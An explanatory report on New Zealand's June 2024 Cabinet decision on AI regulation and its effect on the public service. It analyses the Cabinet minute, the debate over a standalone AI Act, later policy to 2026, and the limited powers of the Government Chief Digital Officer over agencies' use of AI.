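# New Zealand's 2024 Cabinet decision on artificial intelligence and what it meant for the public service

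## What Cabinet decided in June 2024

On 26 June 2024 a committee of New Zealand's Cabinet set the government's approach to artificial intelligence (AI). The ministers agreed to keep any regulation of AI "proportionate and risk-based", to prefer existing mechanisms to a standalone AI Act, and to encourage government agencies to adopt the technology. The decision changed no laws and provided no new funding. Ministers and officials have still treated it as the basis of the country's AI policy, and the national AI Strategy of 2025 builds on it.

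Judith Collins, the minister who proposed the decision, held two portfolios that covered AI. As Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, she dealt with AI in the wider economy, on advice from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE). As Minister for Digitising Government, she dealt with the state's own use of AI, supported by officials in the Department of Internal Affairs. The department's chief executive was also the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO), who leads digital matters across the public service. Collins could therefore put a single paper to Cabinet covering both areas. By 2025, different ministers held the two portfolios. In MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025), the Cabinet paper for the AI Strategy, Shane Reti wrote as Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology and left AI in the public service to "my colleague, the Minister for Digitising Government".

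### Papers, committees and minutes

Cabinet is the meeting where New Zealand's senior ministers make the government's collective decisions. *Cabinet government*, an entry in the government's online encyclopedia Te Ara, explains that no Act of Parliament establishes Cabinet or sets out its powers. It works by convention, and the Cabinet Manual describes its procedures. A Cabinet decision is therefore an instruction within the executive. Ministers and departments have to follow it, but it puts no legal duty on anyone outside government, and a later Cabinet can replace it without going to Parliament.

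The process starts with a Cabinet paper, which sets out a minister's case for a course of action and ends with numbered recommendations. The Cabinet Manual, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), says that almost every paper goes to a committee first. After the committee meets, the Cabinet Office writes a minute of decision, which is the formal record. DPMC's *Cabinet minutes* (2017), part of a guide to Cabinet procedure, says that a minute usually follows the paper's recommendations, with changes to reflect the discussion, and omits the discussion itself.

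The paper's arguments are the minister's, and only the numbered points in the minute are the government's decisions. In her paper, which MBIE released as *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Collins called the regulatory approach "light-touch", but that phrase is in neither the recommendations nor the minute. She also suggested a review of progress in mid-2025, and wrote that the Crown "may have Treaty of Waitangi obligations" arising from AI (the Treaty is the 1840 agreement between the Crown and Māori chiefs). Neither point is in the recommendations.

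The verb at the head of each point in a minute shows how far it commits anyone:

- "Noted" puts a fact on the record. Ministers have seen it and nobody need do anything.
- "Agreed" adopts a policy, which then binds all ministers collectively.
- "Directed" instructs officials, often with a deadline. A model sentence in the Ministry for the Environment's *Cabinet Paper Template* has ministers "direct the Ministry of Examples to provide a progress update" by a set month.
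- "Invited" asks a minister to act. The word is softer because ministers answer individually for their own portfolios, though colleagues who attach a date to an invitation expect the minister to keep it.

### What the previous government had ordered

Collins could build on a decision by the previous, Labour-led government, whose full Cabinet considered an item on AI on 24 July 2023. The five-point minute is in MBIE's *Additional Item* (2023). Cabinet noted that the opportunities and risks of AI merited "further focused work". It directed MBIE, with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, Internal Affairs, Statistics NZ and others, to report to the responsible ministers by early 2024 on developing a cross-agency work programme. It agreed that the programme should cover the public sector and the wider economy, address governance as well as economic and social development, and consider national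 security. It also agreed that New Zealand should explore taking part in multilateral work on AI governance. Finally, it noted that the digital economy minister, Ginny Andersen, would mention the programme in public.

A new coalition government led by the National Party took office in November 2023. Collins's June 2024 paper does not mention the 2023 minute, but much of the substance carried over. The cross-agency work programme returned as an "integrated cross-portfolio work programme", again with MBIE coordinating and Internal Affairs helping. The old programme's subjects (public sector, economy, security and international rules) correspond closely to four of the new paper's five headings.

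In 2024 ministers said what kind of regulation they preferred and that they wanted more AI in use. In 2023 they had ordered work on what New Zealand's policy should be, but had taken no view on legislation. The emphasis also changed, from opportunities and risks together in the first point of the 2023 minute to the benefits of greater uptake in the first point of the 2024 minute.

### The paper's five domains

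Collins began by claiming that New Zealand was behind its peers in using AI. The paper cites a 2023 survey by the research firm Verian in which over 66% of New Zealanders were extremely or very concerned about AI causing harm through malicious use, lack of regulation or unintended consequences. It also cites a survey of 200 senior business leaders by the technology company Datacom, in which 49% had not yet adopted AI in their organisation or did not plan to. In response, Collins proposed "decisions and actions in five domains".

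The first domain, a strategic approach, covered general policy. It included a public statement of support for AI, a position on regulation, and the use of an international standard, the OECD AI Principles, as a guide. The second domain was AI in public services. Collins described work the GCDO was already doing, such as guidance for agencies and help with trials, and mentioned that ACC, the state accident insurer, had recently tried generative AI on back-office tasks.

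The third domain was the wider economy. Collins had already asked MBIE for guidance to firms on managing risk and for an "AI Roadmap" to support uptake in the private sector. The paper proposed that other ministers seek advice on AI work in their own portfolios, and that MBIE combine this work into one programme. In the fourth domain, international work, new AI initiatives were appearing faster than a small foreign ministry could follow them, so Collins wanted the ministry to advise on which ones were worth the effort. The fifth domain, national security, required the least, because DPMC already ran a programme on "emerging, critical, and sensitive technologies" and the two streams of work only needed to coordinate.

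None of this came with funding. Collins wrote that further work would depend on agencies' ability to resource their own projects.

### The minute's twelve points

Nicola Willis, the Minister of Finance, chaired the Cabinet Economic Policy Committee when it considered the paper. Winston Peters and David Seymour, the leaders of the two smaller coalition parties, also attended. The Prime Minister is not on the attendance list, but someone from the Prime Minister's office is. The minute (ECO-24-MIN-0119) was released with the paper, MBIE's *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The minute's points are as follows.

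| Point | Verb | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noted | Greater use of AI can help deliver better outcomes for people |
| 2 | Agreed | Proportionate and risk-based regulation where needed, with existing mechanisms preferred to a standalone AI Act |
| 3 | Agreed | Promote the OECD AI Principles as a key direction |
| 4 | Noted | The GCDO's role in leading work to accelerate responsible AI use in public services |
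| 5 | Agreed | Encourage government agencies to adopt AI while managing the risks |
| 6 | Directed | Agencies to send MBIE inputs for a cross-portfolio work programme by the end of August 2024 |
| 7 | Invited | Collins to bring that programme to the committee by September 2024 |
| 8 | Noted | DPMC's national security work can coordinate with the programme |
| 9 | Directed | The foreign ministry to lead advice on which international AI initiatives to prioritise |
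| 10 | Noted | MBIE, with Internal Affairs, would support the programme's development |
| 11 | Noted | The Privacy Commissioner's concerns, and that agencies may consider how existing regulatory settings apply to AI |
| 12 | Invited | Collins to give visibility to AI work already under way |

Five of the twelve points in Cabinet's decision only record something, three adopt policy, and four assign tasks. The only tasks with dates concern the work programme for the economy. For the public service, Cabinet agreed to encourage AI adoption and made one note about the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO). No point directs an agency to act on its own use of AI or sets a deadline for the GCDO to produce anything.

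Ministers accepted Collins's recommendations almost word for word. The paper had eleven, and the minute adds a point about the Privacy Commissioner as its eleventh. The Commissioner had warned, in the paper's consultation section, that the work programme would take too long. Minutes leave out discussion, so it is unclear from this one who asked for the addition. The addition is mild, since it provides only that agencies "may consider" the question the Commissioner wanted answered.

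### The OECD AI Principles

The only outside standard in the minute comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, including New Zealand. Its council adopted the Principles on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI and amended them in November 2023, according to the background note in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A fuller revision followed at a ministerial meeting on 2–3 May 2024, less than two months before Collins's paper reached the committee.

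The name covers two lists of five, both of which Collins set out in an appendix. One consists of values for anybody who builds or uses AI:

- well-being, and growth that is inclusive and sustainable
- respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy counted among these values
- transparency about AI systems, and results that people can explain
- systems that are safe, secure and robust
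- accountability

The five recommendations on the other list are for governments to invest in research, foster an AI "ecosystem", shape an enabling policy environment, prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally. When Reti wrote in 2025 that the AI Strategy followed the "five main principles", he named these recommendations, which do not include transparency or accountability.

Countries that sign up to the Principles are called "adherents". Collins's appendix describes their obligations as "soft law", which the OECD does not enforce but which adherents are strongly expected to put into effect. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a legal tracker, describes a slightly weaker duty, a political commitment with an expectation that adherents will try to implement the text. The OECD backs this expectation with review. The OECD (2024) assessed how adherents had implemented the Recommendation and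 whether it was still relevant. An adherent that had done little would risk embarrassment in such a review but would not face a penalty.

New Zealand already adhered to the Principles when the committee met, so point 3 added no international obligation. Ministers agreed to promote the Principles at home, as a direction for their own departments and a signal to everyone else. The Principles are broad enough that EU countries adhere to them while also being subject to the EU's AI Act, so agreeing to promote them does not by itself favour passing an AI law or going without one.

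### When Cabinet agreed

Sources differ on the date of Cabinet's decision. The minute is dated 26 June 2024, but according to MBIE's web page for the paper, Cabinet agreed to the approach in July, and the NZ Herald reported that Collins presented the paper to Cabinet on 24 July. MBIE's cover sheet gives 25 July as the publication date, so the Herald probably mistook the release for the meeting.

MBIE's "July" is harder to dismiss, because under the Cabinet Manual nobody may act on a committee's decision until full Cabinet has confirmed or amended it. The exception is an item on which Cabinet or the Prime Minister has given the committee "power to act", and the AI minute records no such power. Confirmation generally comes at the next Cabinet meeting, when ministers go through a report of the committee's recent decisions. New Zealand Cabinet's *Report of the Cabinet Economic Policy Committee*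 (2024) for the period to 31 May, for example, went to Cabinet on Tuesday 4 June, because the Monday was a public holiday. The report for the period to 9 August went to Cabinet on Monday 12 August.

The report covering the AI item is CAB-24-MIN-0246, for the period to 28 June. Its title and number are in DPMC's *Results of Actions to Speed Up the Recovery from the North Island* (2024), a release about a storm recovery paper that went to the same committee meeting. The likely date of confirmation is the next Monday, 1 July, though this is inferred from the calendar.

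Cabinet almost certainly did not change the committee's decision. When Cabinet amends a committee's decision, a new Cabinet minute replaces the committee's, and later documents would normally cite the replacement. But on 30 June 2025 full Cabinet cited the committee's minute, ECO-24-MIN-0119, in the minute MBIE released with Reti's paper. Collins also referred to "Cabinet's confirmed approach to AI" in an October 2024 press release that Scoop carried.

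One news story seems to contradict this. On 3 July the public broadcaster RNZ reported in *AI for school tutoring, instant medical analysis part of NZ's future* (2024) that its request for a Cabinet paper on AI had been refused because the policy was under live consideration, and Collins told RNZ much the same. But RNZ dated neither the refusal nor the interview, and either could have come before 1 July. By 8 July officials were preparing to publish the paper. MBIE's *Science, Innovation and Technology*, a list of briefings to the minister, includes one from that day called "Proactive release: AI Cabinet paper".

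A Cabinet committee agreed to the approach on 26 June, full Cabinet confirmed the decision, probably on 1 July, and publication followed on 25 July. In his paper, Reti blurred the first two steps by asking ministers to note that "Cabinet agreed" the approach in June 2024. The Cabinet Office's minute of the 2025 meeting states more precisely that the Cabinet Economic Policy Committee agreed to it.

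Confirmation on 1 July would have left agencies two months to send MBIE their contributions to the work programme. It is unclear whether Collins brought the finished programme back in September. No title on MBIE's list of briefings for that month refers to it, but the ministry withheld two titles. On 2 October MBIE sent Collins a briefing called "AI Strategy: Approach and timeframes", which suggests that the programme was becoming a strategy by then. On 30 June 2025 Cabinet agreed to publish the strategy, and Reti told colleagues that it "puts flesh on" what they had agreed the year before.

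## What "light-touch" and "risk-based" mean, and the case for no AI Act

Collins described her approach to regulation as "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based". "Light-touch" refers to how much regulation there should be, and "risk-based" to where it should apply. Cabinet adopted "proportionate" and "risk-based" in June 2024. It adopted "light-touch" only on 30 June 2025, when, according to the minute that MBIE released, ministers agreed to signal a "light touch, principles-based approach" through the AI Strategy. The term "risk-based" does not appear in that minute.

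### Two kinds of restraint

Light-touch regulation means as few new rules as possible. Collins came closest to defining it in the summary of the paper that MBIE released, which says the government should consider further intervention only to "unlock innovation or address acute risks". She did not say what makes a risk acute. The recommendations and the minute omit her test and provide for regulation "where needed". A minister who wanted a new rule in 2024 therefore had to persuade colleagues that it was needed, but did not have to show an acute risk.

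Risk-based regulation applies stricter rules to more dangerous activities. Under New Zealand's Food Act 2014, for example, a restaurant needs a registered food control plan but a school cake stall does not. Risk-based rules can still be demanding. The European Union's AI Act is risk-based, and it is the best-known example of the kind of statute Collins wanted to avoid.

EU legislators sorted uses of AI into tiers in advance and wrote the tiers into the AI Act. They banned a few practices and listed others as high-risk, including public authorities' use of AI to decide who qualifies for benefits. High-risk uses will require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight once that part of the Act applies. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure rules, and most other uses face almost no requirements.

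Cabinet's version starts when somebody identifies a risk, rather than from a list of systems. Officials then ask whether existing law deals with the risk, and if it does not, they look to guidance, a code or an amendment before they consider an AI statute. Whoever wants a new rule therefore has to show that there is a problem, whereas in the EU the developer of a listed system will have to show that it has the risks under control before selling it.

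### Whether existing law is enough

Collins's case against an AI Act starts from the laws New Zealand already has. She wrote that its privacy, consumer protection and human rights laws are "largely principles-based and technology neutral", and that the government can update them when it needs to. A technology-neutral law applies to conduct regardless of the tool used, so an employer who rejects job applicants because of their race breaks the law whether or not they use software to do it.

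The claim is plausible, but Collins did not test it. Her paper proposed no regulation, so it did not need a regulatory impact statement, in which officials define a problem and compare ways of solving it. Reti's 2025 paper was exempt for the same reason. Neither paper gave ministers a formal comparison of existing law with an AI Act.

A refused benefit application shows how far existing law applies to AI. A welfare agency might use an AI system to assess applications and reject one because the system flagged the applicant's income as understated.

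The applicant would probably begin by asking for the reasons behind the decision. Section 23 of the Official Information Act 1982 entitles people to written reasons for a decision about them, including the findings of fact and the information those findings were based on. If the agency refuses, the Ombudsman can investigate. But Parliament wrote the section for human decision-makers, and it does not specify how much an agency must explain when a model produced the finding. If the agency said only that the system gave the application a high risk score, the answer would be accurate but would not help the applicant much.

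The Privacy Act 2020 requires agencies to take reasonable steps to check that personal information is accurate and relevant before they use it. The applicant can see what the agency holds and ask for corrections. This works well if the income record was wrong, but is less helpful if the record was right and the system drew a bad inference from it, because the agency can decline the correction and attach the applicant's objection to the file. The Privacy Commissioner has also said that he can issue only token fines by the standards of Australia and other countries, according to a fact box beside a 2024 NZ Herald column by Andrew Lensen, a senior lecturer in AI at Victoria University of Wellington.

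The system might wrongly flag disabled applicants more often than others. The Human Rights Act 1993 and the Bill of Rights Act 1990 forbid public agencies to discriminate on grounds such as disability, race and sex unless they can justify it. The applicant does not have to prove intent but does have to show a pattern, and the agency holds the data on everyone else.

Finally, the applicant can challenge the decision. A benefits review committee can reconsider it, and the Social Security Appeal Authority can hear an appeal. For most people these are better routes than judicial review, in which the High Court examines whether a decision was lawful and usually sends an unlawful one back to the agency. But judicial review can address some questions specific to automation. An official who simply adopts the system's output may have failed to use the judgement Parliament gave them. If no official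 was involved, the court would ask whether the welfare statute lets a machine decide. Parliament has expressly authorised some agencies, including Customs, to automate decisions.

Collins was right that there are "some guardrails", and an applicant with time and a good lawyer might use several. But almost all of them depend on the applicant complaining after being refused. None expressly requires the agency to disclose that it used AI, test the system for bias beforehand, or provide a human decision-maker on request. An AI Act could impose those duties, but so could amendments to the Privacy Act or the Official Information Act.

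The Privacy Commissioner has taken roughly this middle position. In his comment on the 2024 paper, he agreed that New Zealand did not yet need an AI-specific law, but he wanted quick work on how existing law applied, to show whether it needed strengthening. The Digital Regulators Forum, a group he had convened, had agreed to explore guidance for businesses. A year later, in a comment on Reti's paper, which MBIE also released, he wrote that he had "yet to see" any analysis of where existing rules worked and where they had gaps. He still did not want an AI law, but he now wrote of "known regulatory gaps" that put New Zealand behind its peers, and proposed updating the Privacy Act as an achievable first step.

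### Speculated harms and present ones

Collins also argued that AI has too many uses for a single law. She wrote that rules built on "predicted uses" or "speculated harms" might be too broad in many contexts and damage productivity. She preferred options that the government could change more easily, such as voluntary guidance, industry codes, technical standards and audit requirements. Audit requirements can be binding, so she was not proposing only voluntary measures.

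This is a good argument against a law that treats AI as one thing. The same language model can summarise a meeting or assess a benefit claim, and a rule strict enough for assessing claims would be absurd for summarising meetings. The argument is weaker against the EU's method, which regulates mostly by use. A defender of Collins can answer that listing uses in a law means predicting which ones will matter. The European Commission drafted its Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

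David Harvey, a retired district court judge, defended the government on similar grounds in *Law & society*, a column for the New Zealand Listener (Harvey, 2024). He warned that uniform rules might not suit such a varied technology, and that different authorities might interpret and revise them inconsistently. He argued that a lighter approach would leave room to experiment, and opposed "overactive government interference in areas where the risks are not clearly identified". He gave no example of an AI law that had caused the problems he feared. His point about inconsistency also applies to broad principles, since regulators and courts have to interpret those too.

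Harvey was answering Lensen, who had argued that the government was ignoring problems with data privacy, political polarisation and unequal public services, and that these would grow without legislation. Other academics have since pointed to actual rather than speculative harms. In *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* (Mitchell, 2026), Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, said that people were already using AI to make sexualised images of others without consent, mostly of women and girls. Harvey's objection does not apply to a risk this clearly identified, and Collins's own test would allow the government to act on it.

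The record of updating existing law is mixed. The Privacy Commissioner used powers under the Privacy Act to issue a Biometric Processing Privacy Code, which took effect in November 2025. The code covers technologies such as facial recognition and requires organisations to consider whether their use is proportionate. This is close to what Collins had in mind, because a regulator adapted an existing law to one risky use of AI without Parliament having to pass new legislation.

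Laura McClure, a backbench MP for ACT, one of the coalition parties, proposed a bill on deepfakes that would extend existing offences about intimate recordings to synthetic images. It passed its first reading on 20 May 2026 and was before a select committee in October, according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026). In The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* (2026), Gehan Gunasekara, a privacy law specialist at the University of Auckland, criticised such "ad hoc legislation about whatever might win votes" and called for an office to develop rules more systematically.

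### Whether reassurance speeds adoption

The economic argument is that businesses are slow to adopt AI partly because they do not know what rules are coming, so a promise to limit regulation will encourage them. Collins relied mainly on four surveys, including the Verian and Datacom surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Result | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verian, 2023 | The public | Over 66% very or extremely concerned about malicious use, lack of regulation or unintended harm | Points towards more regulation |
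| Datacom, 2023 | 200 senior business leaders | 49% had not taken up AI or did not plan to | Measures uptake, not the reason for it |
| Qrious, 2021 | Businesses | 28% reported a good understanding of the legal and ethical implications | Supports clearer guidance |
| Xero | Small businesses | 78% of New Zealand respondents concerned that AI was outpacing regulation | Points towards more regulation |

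None of these results measures fear of a future AI Act. The Qrious figure comes closest to supporting Collins, but firms that do not understand the existing law need it explained, and a promise to pass no new statute would not explain it. The Verian and Xero respondents were worried about too little regulation. Harvey put public concern about unregulated AI at 72% but did not explain how a lighter approach would reduce it.

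The Xero result can be read more charitably. A firm that thinks regulation is lagging may expect it to catch up suddenly, and may delay investing until it does. A credible promise of restraint would help such a firm, but a Cabinet decision offers only limited assurance because the next Cabinet can reverse it.

Other evidence in the two Cabinet papers points to more ordinary obstacles. Collins cited a Westpac report that identified a lack of skills and strategic vision, poor access to data, and cost as obstacles. MBIE's *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand*, a chapter of the AI Strategy, lists regulatory uncertainty first among the barriers but gives no survey figure for it. It does give one for skills: 43% of the non-users in Datacom's 2024 survey said lack of expertise was their main reason for not adopting AI.

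The public did not become less worried either. The Privacy Commissioner's 2025 comment cites a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, in which four out of five New Zealanders did not think current regulation of AI was adequate. Collins's argument that mistrust was holding back the spread of AI is doubtful. Lensen told Mitchell that figures from AI companies such as Anthropic suggest New Zealanders are among the world's heaviest users of AI tools, while surveys put them among the most distrustful, a distrust he thought was healthy. People evidently use products they do not trust, which weakens both the claim that New Zealand must regulate to raise uptake and the claim that it must refrain from regulating to do so.

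### From work programme to strategy

Neither Reti's June 2025 paper nor the minute mentions the work programme that Collins was to bring back by September 2024. Both go straight from the 2024 decision to the strategy, which MBIE published in July 2025.

Reti justified the strategy mainly by its benefits for growth and reputation. He cited a forecast by Accenture and Microsoft, two companies that sell AI services, that generative AI could add as much as $75 billion to the economy by 2038. New Zealand was the only OECD country without an AI strategy, and international rankings of AI readiness often consider whether a country has one. He called the strategy "symbolically important" and expected MBIE's guidance for businesses to matter as much in practice. Officials had shown a draft to universities, industry and others in April. Most agreed that the country needed a strategy, but many wanted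 more direct government intervention, including investment in infrastructure.

The strategy brought no new regulation. Its most specific commitment, which Cabinet approved in the same minute, is that New Zealand's rules will be "no more restrictive than comparator countries in the OECD". Ministers did not name the comparators. The commitment sets a maximum that changes with other countries' rules, but no minimum. If Australia passed stricter rules, New Zealand could either follow or do nothing without breaking the commitment.

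Lensen (2025), in *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'*, placed New Zealand among "the most relaxed nations" on AI regulation. He later told The Spinoff that this could become a problem for trade, since the country's partners all had some form of AI regulation and New Zealand looked "out of touch". He suggested copying Australia's or the EU's rules, which large technology companies would find easier to follow than separate New Zealand ones. His suggestion answers part of the productivity argument, but only for firms that already comply with the foreign rules.

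### The parties and the 2026 election

Australia announced an Office of AI in its prime minister's department in July 2026, and New Zealand's Labour Party promised one too on 9 September. RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) reports that the office would sit in DPMC, use existing resources and coordinate policy under a senior minister. Labour would also create an online safety regulator and look for gaps in existing law. It could not say how much the plan would cost. The New Zealand Labour Party's *Making AI work for NZ* (2026) attacks the "light-touch" approach for leaving too many decisions to large technology companies, and promises standards to keep decisions that affect people's lives "accountable to people".

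None of the commitments that RNZ listed is a standalone AI Act. Labour and National disagreed more about who should look for gaps in the law than about the form the law should take. Labour wanted an office to do this. National's technology spokesperson, Penny Simmonds, preferred to leave it to departments and warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios", according to News Wire. ACT's leader, David Seymour, wanted somebody in government to monitor developments overseas.

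The Green Party's plan went much further and is the most relevant to the benefit example. It would ban fully automated decisions in public services wherever they could make a substantive difference to someone's life. People could challenge or opt out of AI-assisted decisions, and public registers would list the systems agencies use. The benefit applicant would then know about the system and could ask for a person to decide instead.

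The election on 7 November did not settle the matter. The final count gave National, ACT and New Zealand First 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority (News Wire, *Winston Peters stays silent as coalition talks with Opportunity begin*, 2026). They need the centrist Opportunity Party, which Prime Minister Christopher Luxon repeatedly ruled out working with during the campaign (Xinhua, *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock*, 2026).

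The Opportunity Party is unlikely to make AI regulation a condition of its support. *Opportunity Party names election candidates* (Edwards, 2026) reported in March that the party had promised a policy on "harnessing AI", but the five non-negotiable demands in *Our Bottom Lines for 2026* (Opportunity Party, 2026) concern market competition, political integrity, health, the oceans and climate. If the talks succeed, the light-touch approach will probably survive, unless the party raises AI as a lower-priority request.

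Luxon met Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong, on 29 November. In *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, Oliver (2026) thought a new government was unlikely to form before the new year. If the parties cannot agree, the country will have to vote again. Luxon's ministers remain in office as caretakers and by convention put off major new policy, so the decisions of 2024 and 2025 stand for now.

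## How much authority the decision gave the Government Chief Digital Officer

The June 2024 decision gave the GCDO political backing on AI but no new power over agencies. Cabinet "noted" the GCDO's role without adding to it, and Collins's paper left each agency to decide on its own use of AI. She proposed that "light-touch coordination" continue. Here "light-touch" refers to how the centre of government deals with departments, not how the state regulates business.

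### The Commissioner's email

The role that ministers noted was already 11 months old. On 26 July 2023, two days after the Labour-led Cabinet had considered its own item on AI, Hughes emailed the heads of government agencies and gave "leadership of AI across the Public Service" to the GCDO, Paul James (Hughes, 2024, *System leadership of artificial intelligence*). Hughes was then Public Service Commissioner, the official who appoints departmental chief executives and reviews their performance. DPMC released the email in 2024.

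Hughes said the finer details were still to come, but he expected James to coordinate governance and the setting of standards, find out how agencies were using AI, help them adopt it, and work with suppliers on protections. Hughes wanted a "measured approach that balances benefits and risk". Interim guidance from the same month recommended that agencies block generative AI tools until they had applied its advice. A year later Cabinet wrote of accelerating responsible use, so the 2024 decision changed the emphasis of the job more than its authority.

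The email cites no law, but its most likely basis is section 56 of the *Public Service Act 2020*, which lets the Commissioner designate a chief executive as a "system leader" to coordinate best practice in a subject area. The section does not require the designation to take a particular form. The Government Chief Digital Officer describes leading AI use as part of being the "Digital system lead", which suggests that Hughes was adding AI to an existing designation.

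### Leading, advising and compelling

Section 57 of the Act requires chief executives to carry out standards but not guidance. Parliament amended the Act in June 2026 but did not change these provisions, so the GCDO's statutory position on AI is the same as in 2024.

| Activity | Basis | What an agency has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | Designation under section 56 | Nothing specific |
| Advising | Written guidance under section 57 | Consider it and make its own decision |
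| Setting standards | Written standards under section 57, if the minister agrees | Implement them, if it is a public service agency |
| Compelling | No general power | Answer to its minister and the Commissioner |

*Government Settings*, the Public Service Commission's guide for Crown entities (public bodies that are legally separate from ministers), describes the GCDO as having "no regulatory or legislative powers" and relying mainly on Cabinet mandates for influence. This slightly understates the GCDO's authority, because a standard set under section 57 binds chief executives, although the GCDO cannot fine an agency that ignores one.

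The GCDO has used firmer tools outside AI. Government departments "must meet" two web standards that took effect in March 2025, according to the GCDO's *Standards & guidance*. An agency that wants to buy its own servers instead of cloud services needs an exception, and the GCDO's *Digital Investment Office* lists managing those approvals among the office's tasks. The main documents in the GCDO's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* collection are a framework, guidance and a work programme. None is labelled a standard, though James could have asked his minister to agree to one at any time after Hughes gave him the role.

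### An agency that ignored the guidance in 2024

Suppose the welfare agency in the earlier benefit example had started using a generative AI tool on applications in July 2024 without first doing the privacy risk assessment that the interim guidance advised. James could have asked its chief executive to stop, offered help and told his minister. With the minister's agreement, he could have turned the advice into a standard for the whole public service. He could not have ordered the agency to switch off the tool, withheld its budget or disciplined anyone. If the agency had broken the Privacy Act, the Privacy Commissioner could have stepped in, with or without guidance from the GCDO.

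The strongest pressure available was the Public Service Commissioner's review of the chief executive's performance. In November 2024, Public Service Commission officials briefed Nicola Willis, then Minister for the Public Service, on how this might work for AI. *Supporting AI uptake in the public service* (Public Service Commission, 2024) suggests that Cabinet set clear expectations, perhaps including targets for uptake, which the Commission could then write into its expectations of chief executives. Five months after the Cabinet decision, officials evidently thought ministers' expectations were still too vague to enforce. The next update to Cabinet from the GCDO and MBIE had also been delayed to 2025.

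Advice can still change what agencies do. The same officials thought that the GCDO's early guidance, which emphasised risk, had "likely had a chilling effect" on uptake. They gave no figures, but the claim is plausible. A cautious chief executive has good reason to follow advice against a project, because anyone who ignores it will take the blame if the project fails. That reason doesn't apply to advice to adopt AI, which is what Cabinet wanted agencies to do in 2024.

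### Control over spending

The GCDO's authority grew in 2025 through decisions about technology spending in general. On 25 August 2025 Cabinet "agreed" that the GCDO would lead decisions on digital investment and procurement for most public service agencies and Crown entities. In 2024 ministers had only "noted" a role for the GCDO. The GCDO's *Driving down the cost of digital in government* adds that the GCDO would buy technology on behalf of most agencies and develop a "Digital Government Target State", a description of the shared systems the government aims to have. Agencies would have to align their spending with it.

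In *Inside NZ's multi-billion dollar govt procurement changes* (Wright, 2025), the deputy GCDO, Myles Ward, said that the GCDO could now "direct the traffic" and narrow agencies' choices, but described the change as coordination rather than "command and control". Agencies would keep key decisions about specialist systems that only they needed.

Under that exception, the welfare agency could argue that it can still choose its own system for assessing benefit claims, because such a system is specialised. An assistant for summarising meetings is an obvious candidate for central purchase, since dozens of agencies might want the same one. If the welfare agency's argument holds, the GCDO's new authority is weaker over some of the AI uses that could do people the most harm than over routine ones.

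Cabinet endorsed the first version of the Target State on 10 December 2025. Collins's paper, released as the Public Service Commission's *Driving Down the Cost of Digital in Government* (2026), proposed a government app, three joined-up services to showcase AI-enabled access, and "clusters" of agencies that would share systems. Its targets for June 2028 included ten clusters under way and a 15% cut in planned digital investment.

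The paper forecasts smaller and slower savings than Collins announced. In September 2025, the National Party's *Government digital changes to bring big savings* (2025) put the savings at up to $3.9 billion over five years. Collins repeated that figure when she announced the December decisions, in Scoop's *Public Service Digital Transformation Accelerates*. The GCDO's modelling in her paper forecasts $200 million to $330 million by the third year and $2.3 billion to $3.7 billion by the end of the seventh.

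### The move to the Public Service Commission

In the December minute, ministers also agreed to move most of the GCDO's functions from Internal Affairs to the Public Service Commission. A new "functional chief executive", an official who runs one function inside a host department, would lead them for five years and hold the title of GCDO. The minute lists six functions, including setting the direction and standards for digital services and leading investment decisions, but does not name AI in any of them. Collins and the Minister of Finance planned to seek a formal direction under the Crown Entities Act, because Cabinet's instructions to departments do not automatically bind Crown entities.

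The functions moved to the Commission on 1 April 2026 and became a unit called the Government Digital Delivery Agency (GDDA; Government Digital Delivery Agency, 2026). This put the GCDO's expertise and the Commissioner's authority over chief executives in the same organisation. According to the Public Service Commission's *Briefing to the Incoming Minister* from April 2026, the Commissioner was leading the digital function himself until the new chief executive's role was in place.

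The move did not give the GDDA a part in every decision about AI. In June 2026 someone requested any advice it had given on the AI announcement in that year's Budget. In its reply, *Information request regarding advice on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), the Public Service Commission described the GDDA as providing "clear, mandated system leadership for AI across government" but said it had given no advice on the announcement.

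### The same agency in December 2026

The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) could now do more about the welfare agency's AI tool if the agency needed money or a contract for it. The GCDO's *Digital investment and procurement principles* are part of the framework for assessing budget bids. They require agencies to follow the GCDO's guidance as well as its standards, and give GCDO policy precedence over an agency's own. An agency that planned to ignore the AI guidance could therefore expect difficulty getting its bid approved. The guidance is still not a standard under section 57, but Collins had asked ministers to note that agencies would have to follow the principles, and ministers can hold chief executives to that.

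The new authority is weaker once an agency has its money. A team might build a tool within its existing budget, or a supplier might add an AI feature to software the agency already uses. Hughes had warned in 2023 that AI was "being built into many of the tools we use now". In either case, the GCDO would receive no new bid to review, and it still has no general power to order an agency to switch a system off. Advice also does not guarantee compliance. The 2023 guidance told agencies to develop their own AI policies, but MBIE abandoned work on its policy in March 2026, according to *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* (Pennington, 2026).

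Later steps have also focused on shared technology. In May 2026 Ward told a health conference that the government would direct decisions on call centres, cyber security, networks and mobile apps, according to eHealthNews.nz's *National Systems & Strategy*. "It does not make sense for 46 agencies to buy exactly the same thing," he said. On 2 November, five days before the election, the Government Digital Delivery Agency announced that the GCDO had set out roles and responsibilities for digital investment and procurement. Like the August 2025 Cabinet decision, the announcement concerned technology spending rather than AI specifically.

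### The Digital Reset Plan

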